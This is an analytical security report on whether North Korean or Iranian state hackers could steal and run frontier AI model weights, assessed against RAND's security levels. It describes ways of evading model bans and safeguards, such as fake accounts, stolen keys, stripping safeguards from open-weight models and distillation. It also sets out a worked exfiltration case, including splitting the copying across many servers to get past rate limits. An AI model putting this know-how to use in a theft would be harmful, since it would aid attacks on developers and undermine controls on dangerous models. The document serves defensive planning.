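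AI agents can also do much of the searching for a way into a target's systems. Google found a suspected Chinese group using them against a Japanese technology firm. One tool recorded the systems it found and used that record to choose its next step. Another looked for security flaws and checked whether they were real. Google did not report that the group got in.

An AI agent can try many approaches quickly, but this can also hurt the attacker because each failed attempt may set off an alarm. A model that always succeeds on an unmonitored network could fail most of the time against a security team that disconnects machines as soon as it notices suspicious activity. The cases described here don't show how often that would happen.

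### Could North Korea and Iran use the strongest models?

North Korean and Iranian hackers can reach public models despite being banned from many of them. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open Claude accounts. Google found Chinese hackers using software that automatically registers premium accounts and combines many accounts, so losing one hardly matters. Hackers can also steal customers' access keys, as the French-speaking activist did.

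None of these methods switches off a model's safeguards, so hackers would have to trick the model or break into an organization that is allowed to use it with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says some groups have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programs for trusted users. A security company with such access could therefore become an attractive supplier for North Korea to attack.

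Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer an easier way around safeguards because users can remove the safeguards themselves. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap stays under a year, then before the end of 2027 hackers could download a model as capable as the best closed models of late 2026. RAND's OC4 operation lasts a year, so a state that began one now might have such a model before the operation ended. Kimsuky's experiments suggest that some North Korean hackers are preparing to use models this way, although they would need far more computing power to run a large one.

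AI companies also try to shorten the delay by training their models on stronger models' answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company that has released many of its models' weights, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills this way. Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which it thought were less protected. One developer's safeguards may therefore do little to slow the spread of hacking skills if another's are weaker.

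### Defenders have the same tools

AI also helps these hackers' targets. Some of the programmers who received North Korea's fake coding tests asked AI models to check the code, and the models often found the malware easily. Several of those programmers then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. The hackers responded by checking their own tests with AI models, probably to see whether the malware was hidden well enough.

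Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for unknown flaws in software. It helped find one that hackers were about to use, and Google stopped them before they could. Another Google agent, CodeMender, writes fixes. A frontier developer has a further advantage because it can test its own network with a new model, with its safeguards off, before anyone outside the company has access. But finding a weakness helps only if staff fix it, and rebuilding a badly designed network can take years.

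AI may weaken some defences much more than others. Anthropic caught a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognized it. Defences that rely on recognizing known malware will probably weaken most. A limit on outgoing data should hold up better unless the attacker can take control of the machine that enforces it, because even a very skilled attacker must get a terabyte of data past the limit.

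### What would show that the tiers have merged

AI could make every attacker stronger without narrowing the gap between tiers, because Russia and China use it too. A developer still needs to know whether its defences would stop North Korea, however far North Korea is behind China. SL3 could stop working against OC3 attackers even if the gap between OC3 and OC5 stayed the same.

The strongest test of whether the tiers have merged would be to give novices and experienced state-level hackers the same AI model and compare their results against a hardened network with active defenders. If the two groups did about equally well, skill would no longer matter much. If both improved but the experts stayed far ahead, the tiers would still be meaningful, although each security level might need stronger defences.

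Real attacks could also provide evidence. One sign would be a low-skilled group, like the recruiters Hutchins followed, getting through several internal barriers at a company that was watching for intruders. Another would be North Korea or Iran regularly using zero-days in network equipment, as China does. None of the North Korean or Iranian uses of AI described here comes close to either.

OC5 would probably remain separate even then, because a model can't supply the spies and long-established access that such operations rely on. OC2, OC3 and OC4 differ mostly in the number of skilled people and the time they have, and AI is already replacing some of both.

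## Why North Korea or Iran would want frontier weights, and whether they could run them

Nobody has publicly reported North Korean or Iranian hackers trying to copy a frontier model's weights. North Korea's hackers mostly steal money, and Iran's mostly spy on people and disrupt its enemies. But both governments have plausible reasons to want the weights, and running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training one.

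### The two countries' own AI programs

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s, on problems such as forecasting air pollution and preparing for droughts, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). The country's plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasizes AI, according to the United Nations (2026). In November 2026 state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which researchers at Kim Il Sung University built with a software company in Pyongyang, according to The News International's *North Korea unveils 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026).

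Outsiders know little about the model behind North Korea's chatbot. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) describes a paper from June in which researchers at the State Academy of Sciences built a scaled-down version of GPT-2 and used it to help recognize handwriting. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so North Korea's published work is years behind the frontier, though its unpublished work may be more advanced.

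Iran wants to be among the world's top ten AI powers by 2032. Officials first spoke of investing $20 billion but have set aside only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). Despite this small budget, Iran ranks 15th in the world for AI publications, although many of its young specialists are reportedly leaving.

Both programs depend heavily on foreign technology. A researcher at Kim Il Sung University told North Korean media that his institute teaches people to understand and acquire advanced technology and adapt it for use in North Korea, according to The Korea Times (2025). He could equally have meant downloading free models or stealing secret ones.

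### Possible motives for a theft

Hacking is the most obvious use for a stolen model, because the developer could not monitor or ban hackers running their own copy. Iran's hackers have risked being monitored and banned by using commercial models. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that APT42 gave Google's Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get a reply. It also reports that AI sped up what Iran's hackers already did without giving them new abilities, which suggests that a frontier model would be useful to them but hardly essential.

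Official enthusiasm for AI weapons is weaker evidence of interest in frontier weights. In February 2026 Kim Jong Un announced plans for attack systems that use AI (Malay Mail, 2026), and in September he called for more AI in weapons modernization (Reddy, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*, 2026). Iran says its drones can fire missiles that lock on to moving targets by themselves. Such software must run on a small computer inside the weapon, where a trillion-parameter language model would not fit. A model of that size could still help the engineers who write the software.

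The best evidence of intent to steal AI technology concerns North Korea's fake remote workers. According to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), some of them have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and some specifically seek jobs in AI development. The stolen technology can support AI work in North Korea, whose main foreign intelligence agency is reportedly setting up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers.

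In one case, a worker interviewed with an AI organization through a recruiter in Florida. The same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in him, all for AI jobs. This account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, and the worker may only have wanted the salary, since AI jobs pay well. But if 38 North is right about the permission to steal, North Korea wouldn't need a new program to go after an AI developer's secrets.

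North Korea's hackers could threaten to publish stolen weights unless the developer paid. Extortion would suit them because they have experience of demanding ransoms and would not need to run the model. However, the developer would have good reasons to refuse. It could never be sure that the hackers had deleted every copy, and an American company would probably break sanctions law by knowingly paying North Korea.

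North Korea could also sell or trade the weights. It has supplied Iran with missile technology and parts since the 1980s, according to JINSA's *North Korea is Building a New War Playbook From Iran and Ukraine*. It may soon need something new to offer, since much of its recent growth came from military production for Russia's war, according to an analysis described in Sokolin (2026), *North Korea’s surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests*. But North Korea might get a good price for the weights only once, because a buyer needs just one file and can resell it immediately, whereas a missile program needs parts and advice for years.

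Prestige is a motive for both governments. Recorded Future (2025) found that Iran regards domestically developed AI as a matter of national sovereignty and influence. Either government could pass off a stolen model as its own to gain prestige without admitting the theft. North Korea probably would not let the public use one freely. Fountain of Wisdom accepts only questions about science and technology, and it checks whether the user is asking for forbidden knowledge before it answers.

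Finally, Iran might publish the weights in retaliation, much as North Korea published Sony's emails and films. During the 2026 war, Iran struck AI infrastructure in the Persian Gulf and threatened the offices and staff of American AI companies, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Publishing a developer's best model would damage its business and let anyone remove the safeguards, and Iran would not need AI chips to do it. This scenario is speculative, but Iran's hackers often publish what they steal.

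### What a free model already provides

Open-weight models serve several of these purposes and don't have to be stolen. Kim Min-jung, a South Korean expert interviewed by Radio Free Asia, said such models carry the work of tens of thousands of chips across borders "in a single file". Kimsuky already runs freely available models on its own machines. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues that the North Korean government sees AI mainly as a tool for national development. A free model may be good enough for that purpose.

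The best open-weight models are also close to the frontier. HRF, a human rights organization, said in mid-2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was extremely close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on complex coding tasks. HRF gave no measurements, and a model can match the best models at programming but be worse at hacking.

The value of stolen weights depends partly on how long the thief would otherwise have to wait for an equally good free model. If open-weight models are six months behind and the thief needs two months to get the stolen model working, the theft gives a four-month advantage. If the lag were two years, the advantage would be 22 months. Stealing a model before its release would add the time until the release.

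The lag could grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, by choice or on their government's orders. It could also grow if American developers got better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Zhipu, for example, tried to train on answers from Anthropic's models. Even a lag of the same length would matter more if closed models were improving faster, or if one of them could get through well-defended networks and no open model could.

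| Motive | Would an open-weight model do instead? | Effect of a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mostly, since users can remove its safeguards | Theft becomes much more attractive |
| National AI program | Yes, for most purposes | Theft becomes more attractive |
| Extortion | No | The developer has more to lose |
| Sale or barter | No, and free models lower the price | The price rises |
| Prestige | Yes, if the government can pass it off as its own | Small |
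| Retaliation | No | Publishing the weights does more damage |

### How many chips a stolen model needs

If the stolen model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. For the model to answer quickly, the weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, chips designed for the multiplications that models perform. Most accelerators are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs).

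| Nvidia accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| V100, from 2018 | 32 gigabytes | 32 |
| H100, from 2022 | 80 gigabytes | 13 |
| H200, from 2024 | 141 gigabytes | 8 |
| B300, from 2025 | 288 gigabytes | 4 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text each user is working on. Eight H200s would have 128 gigabytes left for this, enough for a few users with long documents or many more with short questions. A larger model, or one that uses two bytes per parameter, would need proportionally more chips.

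A state that stole a model's weights could run them without accelerators, but slowly. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, though they need nearly all of them over a long task. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, the computer has to read 50 gigabytes from memory for every token. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could produce at most ten tokens a second. That is a little faster than most people read, but far too slow to run large numbers of AI agents.

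At $30,000 each, the eight accelerators would cost $240,000, which is cheap by the standards of these governments. Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs, which would bring the total to $720,000. The Binance thieves still held $2.4 billion that no issuer could freeze, more than 3,000 times that higher total.

North Korea's whole hacking workforce would need more accelerators. If one in ten of its roughly 7,000 hackers used the model at any moment, and each group of eight accelerators could serve 50 of them, they would need 14 groups, or 112 accelerators. The smuggled chips would cost about $10 million. AI agents working around the clock would soon need many times that number of accelerators.

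Retraining the model takes far more hardware than running it. Standard methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion parameters would need 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 114 H200s, and many more to finish in a reasonable time. A lighter method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, which needs little more memory than running the model. That may be enough to remove safeguards or improve the model's Korean or Persian. Kim's statement that this kind of extra training needs "just a few older-generation chips" is true of small open-weight models, but a few old chips could not hold a model of this size.

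Neither country can build a competitor to the next frontier model. Kim estimated that training a large model from scratch requires tens of thousands of advanced chips. Even if Iran spent its entire $115 million on accelerators at $90,000 each, it would get fewer than 1,300.

### Chips in North Korea and Iran

Most of the hardware behind North Korea's published AI research dates from 2016 to 2018 or consists of secondhand chips smuggled into the country, according to HRF's summary of a South Korean think tank's report. Thirty-two V100s could hold the model, but they would run it slowly and need fast connections between them. Researchers may avoid mentioning better chips in their papers because doing so would reveal a breach of sanctions.

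North Korea's hacking units may have better equipment than its universities. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026) reports that state agencies were ordering top-of-the-line GPUs through trading companies in China. Most of the orders came from powerful agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research. The report relies on one unnamed source and gives no quantities. But North Korea would need only a handful of these chips to run a stolen model, and it could easily smuggle that many.

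Iran can smuggle small batches of older chips, according to Mohammed Soliman, an analyst quoted by The National. He also points to the country's unreliable electricity, which rules out large data centres, but Iran wouldn't need a large data centre to run one model for a few users. If a server with eight accelerators draws about 10 kilowatts, the 14 servers in the North Korean example would draw 140 kilowatts, which a diesel generator could supply.

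Neither country has to run the model at home. North Korea can lease computing power from cloud companies, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*, which summarizes a study by the researcher Hyuk Kim. The big American cloud companies block Iran, but its hackers have already used hijacked accounts to rent cloud computers. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million would pay for 200 billion tokens. But the weights would then be on somebody else's machines, where the cloud company or an intelligence agency might find them.

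Skilled staff could be harder to get than chips. Free software can spread a model over several accelerators, but a secret design might require changes to that software, and thieves who had stolen only the weights would have to work out the design. North Korean researchers showed with their GPT-2 project that they can adapt a published design, but that is considerably easier. Iran may have an advantage because its research community is larger. The work might take either country weeks or months, but a government that had stolen the weights would probably succeed.

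Sanctions and export controls would therefore limit how widely North Korea or Iran could use a stolen model, but they probably wouldn't stop a small team of hackers from using it.

### How quickly the targets could change

The lack of known attempts to steal weights is weak evidence about what either country will want next year, because both have changed targets quickly. North Korea's hackers attacked Sony to punish it, then robbed Bangladesh's central bank 15 months later. Iran was deceiving computer science professors by email in 2025, and in 2026, after a war that AI companies had no part in starting, it threatened those companies' staff.

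Changes like these need only an order. 38 North reports that some of North Korea's remote workers already receive short-notice assignments as priorities change.

A government can become interested in model weights much faster than its hackers can acquire new skills. The strongest defences take years to build, so a developer that waited for signs of interest from North Korea or Iran would start too late. Developers would be safer assuming that either government may want the weights whenever closed models are well ahead of free ones, and planning around what its hackers can do.

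## Would partial security stop them? Expert ratings and a worked case

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has the most detailed public ratings of attackers' chances of stealing model weights. It scores five tiers of attacker on each of 38 routes to the weights. The scores are expert judgments about tiers, and none is specific to North Korea, Iran or any other country. But they indicate where moving up from OC3 to OC4 would help an attacker and where it would not.

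### How RAND rated the attackers

RAND's researchers asked experts how feasible each route was for each tier, then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. They also held workshops afterward where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND calls the final scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND ignored claims that a tier could not do something when known attacks showed that it could.

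A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for one operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. If an attack route involves beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the target has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so a 5 for deceiving staff does not mean a more than 80 percent chance of stealing a model.

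| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after a break-in | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using one zero-day | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with code the developer uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting a candidate hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
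| Reaching an isolated network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all 38 routes (calculated from RAND's scores) | 2.66 | 3.45 | 4.24 |

On average, scores rise as much from OC3 to OC4 as from OC4 to OC5. The gap between OC3 and OC5 is widest for getting a candidate hired, getting past physical access controls and using leverage over the organization, where scores rise from 1 to 5. OC3 attackers already have the top score for deceiving staff and expanding access after a break-in, the two skills North Korea's thefts have relied on.

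The experts rated an OC4 operation, with its hundred people and state resources, no better than an OC3 operation at breaching isolated networks, and they rated OC5 two points higher. If they were right, a mid-tier state that concentrated its effort would get better at many things but not at breaching these networks.

The averages probably make OC3 attackers look too strong. For each route, RAND scored the most capable actor in the tier, which might be a criminal gang for one route and a disgruntled employee for another. No single attacker is that good at everything. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly, including deceiving staff and tampering with AI software.

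The OC3 attackers' score of 1 for getting a candidate hired already looks doubtful. RAND generally puts a security measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks, so measures aimed specifically at planted candidates would first appear at SL4. Yet North Koreans using false names get jobs at hundreds of companies a year. They apply so widely that their success rate at any one company may still be below 20 percent, but a developer aiming for SL3 should not skip checks for planted candidates because of the low score. RAND's table gives OC3 attackers a score of 1 on nine routes, although the figure in its text is eight.

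### A separate scale for research ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to research ideas in 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 routes. The experts judged each route as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those for weights.

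The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five tiers of attacker. Each level adds to the protections for weights. ISL3 includes insider-threat programs and formal classification of information. ISL4 and ISL5 can require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. The main principle is compartmentalization, which means each person knows only part of the work.

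Experts rated several attack routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, former employees and tampered software. The experts worried most about human sources. Limiting outgoing data would do almost nothing to protect ideas, so a developer could prevent North Korea from stealing its weights and still lose the methods used to create them.

For North Korea and Iran, though, the ideas are worth less than the weights. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and neither country could train a competitor to a frontier model. But either could sell the method to a country that can.

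### Which attackers the developers plan to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to its more dangerous models, was not designed for state hackers. In 2025 Anthropic judged the standard by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". That May, it also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A North Korean programmer hired under a false name would probably fall under the wider exclusion, even if he were not especially skilled.

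The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone, but it does promise ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

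The SL4 recommendation also depends on who the likely thieves are, because Anthropic would relax it between parties that had all accepted a credible safety regime. North Korea seems among the least likely states to join one, so it could remain a reason for SL4 even if the United States and China reached an agreement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists controls including encrypted weights, approval by more than one person, rate limits on access, and restricted outgoing connections wherever a model runs. These are sensible measures against this kind of theft, but OpenAI does not specify the rate limits or claim that the controls would stop any particular tier of attacker, and the framework neither includes nor excludes state programs.

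OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities, and while it is developing one with "Critical" capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking.

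Google DeepMind aimed lower. According to an essay published by the US think tank IFP and written by people who developed RAND's scale, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, let alone states. DeepMind may have raised its target since then.

These differences matter because a state can attack whichever frontier developer is least protected, unless it wants a particular company's model. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, expect security to be uneven across the industry if companies regulate themselves.

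No mid-tier state is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights. RAND mentions two leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, and attributes neither to a state. The closest available test of these defences is to take an attack that North Korea carried out and ask how far it would have got against them.

### The Binance attack against SL3 and SL4

Suppose the hackers who robbed Binance tried to steal a model with one terabyte of weights by repeating the same steps, first against a developer with everything on RAND's list for SL3, then against one with everything on its list for SL4. The outcomes in the table are judgments based on those lists.

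| Step at Binance | Equivalent at the developer | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn who runs the wallets | Learn who runs the servers that hold the weights | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Infect an engineer's computer through a fake interview | The same | Probably succeeds | Probably fails on computers with access to the weights |
| Reach two colleagues through an internal AI tool | The same | Uncertain | Probably fails |
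| Deploy a container with a stolen token | Add software to servers that load the weights | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Use the signing service | Read the weights | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Send the money out | Copy a terabyte out | Uncertain | Probably fails |

SL3 does little to stop the first two steps, because engineers still have public profiles and still run unfamiliar code. The developer checks often for compromised machines and plants decoys, so it might discover the hackers if they waited nine days, as they did at Binance. But RAND wrote its list before internal AI tools were common, and a developer could meet most of it while running a tool with too much power over employees' computers.

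The attack would probably fail when the hackers tried to use the stolen token. At SL3, a sensitive action needs more than one person's approval, and the weights are on dedicated machines that run as little outside code as possible. One engineer's token should not be enough to add software to those machines. However, the hackers controlled two engineers' computers at Binance and deceived several approvers at once at Bybit, so they would have a fair chance of deceiving two approvers here.

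Even then they would need to read the weights. A program running on the server that loads the weights might get around SL3's copy-resistant software. SL4 adds confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it. An intruder who controls the rest of the server should then see only encrypted weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider it ready for large-scale use. If it still isn't ready, the servers that handle customer requests are the weakest part of SL4, because they need both the weights and a connection to the outside world.

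SL4 also restricts machines with access to the weights to approved programs, so a coding assignment from a stranger should not run on the engineer's laptop. The hackers could still infect the machine of a colleague without such access, but they would then need more steps to reach the weights.

### How long the copying would take

The last step depends on simple arithmetic:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

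Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Binance needed about four hours to stop the thefts after they began. In that time, the hackers would have copied the whole model at the faster speed, but only 18 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of it, at the slower one.

SL3 sets no fixed limit in hardware and relies on people and software to notice unusual traffic. A developer that noticed and reacted within an hour would stop the hackers at either speed. SL4 enforces a limit in hardware, which holds even if the hackers control every program on the server.

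The right limit depends on how long hackers might go unnoticed, which was nine days at Binance but seven months at a Michigan manufacturer that Andariel broke into. With a limit of about 0.43 megabits per second, sending out a terabyte would take seven months. That limit would still allow more than 10,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes each, which is probably enough for one server.

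But a developer with many customers has thousands of servers. If hackers controlled 1,000 of them and copied a different part of the weights from each, the same limit on each server would allow 430 megabits per second in total, and the theft would take about five hours. The developer therefore has to limit the combined flow or make it very hard to take over many servers at once. This may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work. Hackers could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

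### The case that strong partial security would keep them out

A thief has to succeed at every stage, and an incomplete copy is nearly worthless. North Korea and Iran are good at the early stages, but neither is publicly known to have copied a terabyte past defenders who were watching for it, or to have broken into a properly isolated network without help from somebody's mistake.

Isolation and limits on outgoing data also work without anyone recognizing the attacker. Even a perfect fake interview does not let an attacker send data out faster than the limit allows. AI can help attackers write better messages or find flaws sooner, but it cannot give them access to a network that has no outside connection. China might get past these defences with spies, tampered hardware or a stock of exploits for network equipment, none of which North Korea or Iran could acquire quickly.

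On this view, SL4 is worth its cost even if China eventually steals the model. RAND designed it to stop most standard operations by the leading states, including China, so it should stop most operations that a weaker state could mount. A developer can test this, because SL4 requires it to keep trying to steal its own weights, through both automated and manual attempts.

Keeping the number of thieves small has value too, because North Korea or Iran might be more likely than China to sell or publish a stolen model.

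### The case that a determined mid-tier state is close to OC4

OC3 attackers already score near the top of the scale on the routes North Korea uses most, with 5 for deceiving staff and 4 for tampering with software. North Korea also has thousands of hackers and billions in stolen cryptocurrency, and its operations look like OC3 mainly because OC3 methods have been enough. RAND warns that the cost of an attack is a poor guide to what a state can afford, because tools and infrastructure built for one operation make the next one much cheaper.

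The skills it lacks are becoming easier to get. Second-hand exploits circulate among governments and criminals, and AI models have already helped small groups find possible zero-days in network equipment. According to IFP's essay, AI is likely to strengthen less-resourced attackers in particular, and defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly because they have to test, approve and coordinate them. If AI supplied enough zero-days to raise an OC3 group's score on that route from 2 to 4, the group would match an OC4 group on one of the routes where the two differ most.

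Patience makes up for some of what these hackers otherwise lack, even against SL3's two layers of defence and SL4's four. If each layer stopped half of all attempts, a single attempt would have a 25 percent chance of getting through SL3 and about a 6 percent chance of getting through SL4. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to 94 percent for SL3 and 48 percent for SL4. Real layers should be stronger than this, unless they share an administrator whose computer the hackers control.

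Isolation also works only if it is maintained. A score of 2 for reaching an isolated network still means a 20 to 40 percent chance per operation, although an attacker who reaches the network must still get a terabyte out of it. OC4 attackers score 5 for finding less secure copies, and one forgotten checkpoint on an ordinary server would let them bypass the isolation.

The best argument on this side is that the case for keeping these states out mostly assumes SL4 security, which Anthropic recommends but will not commit to alone and OpenAI does not mention. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard with non-state attackers in mind. A state that attacked next month would face today's defences, and a hundred people working for a year might well get through defences designed to stop ten working for several months.

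### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides could accept most of the worked case. If the hackers repeated the Binance attack step by step, they would probably fail at SL3 when they tried to add software to the servers. But they should be expected to adapt. With a year to prepare, they could look for a second approver to deceive, a flaw in the approval system or a supplier whose software already runs on those servers. Any of these might be enough at SL3, and the hardware would then not slow the copying. At SL4, the same team would still have to read encrypted weights and get them past a limit it could not switch off. It would probably need either an OC5 attacker's skills or a serious mistake by the developer.

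The most important unknown is therefore how often developers make such mistakes, which they could measure. RAND already asks for elite outside testers at SL3. Without telling the staff on duty, a developer could give such a team control of two administrators' computers for nine days, as the Binance hackers had, and see whether the team can extract a one-terabyte dummy file.
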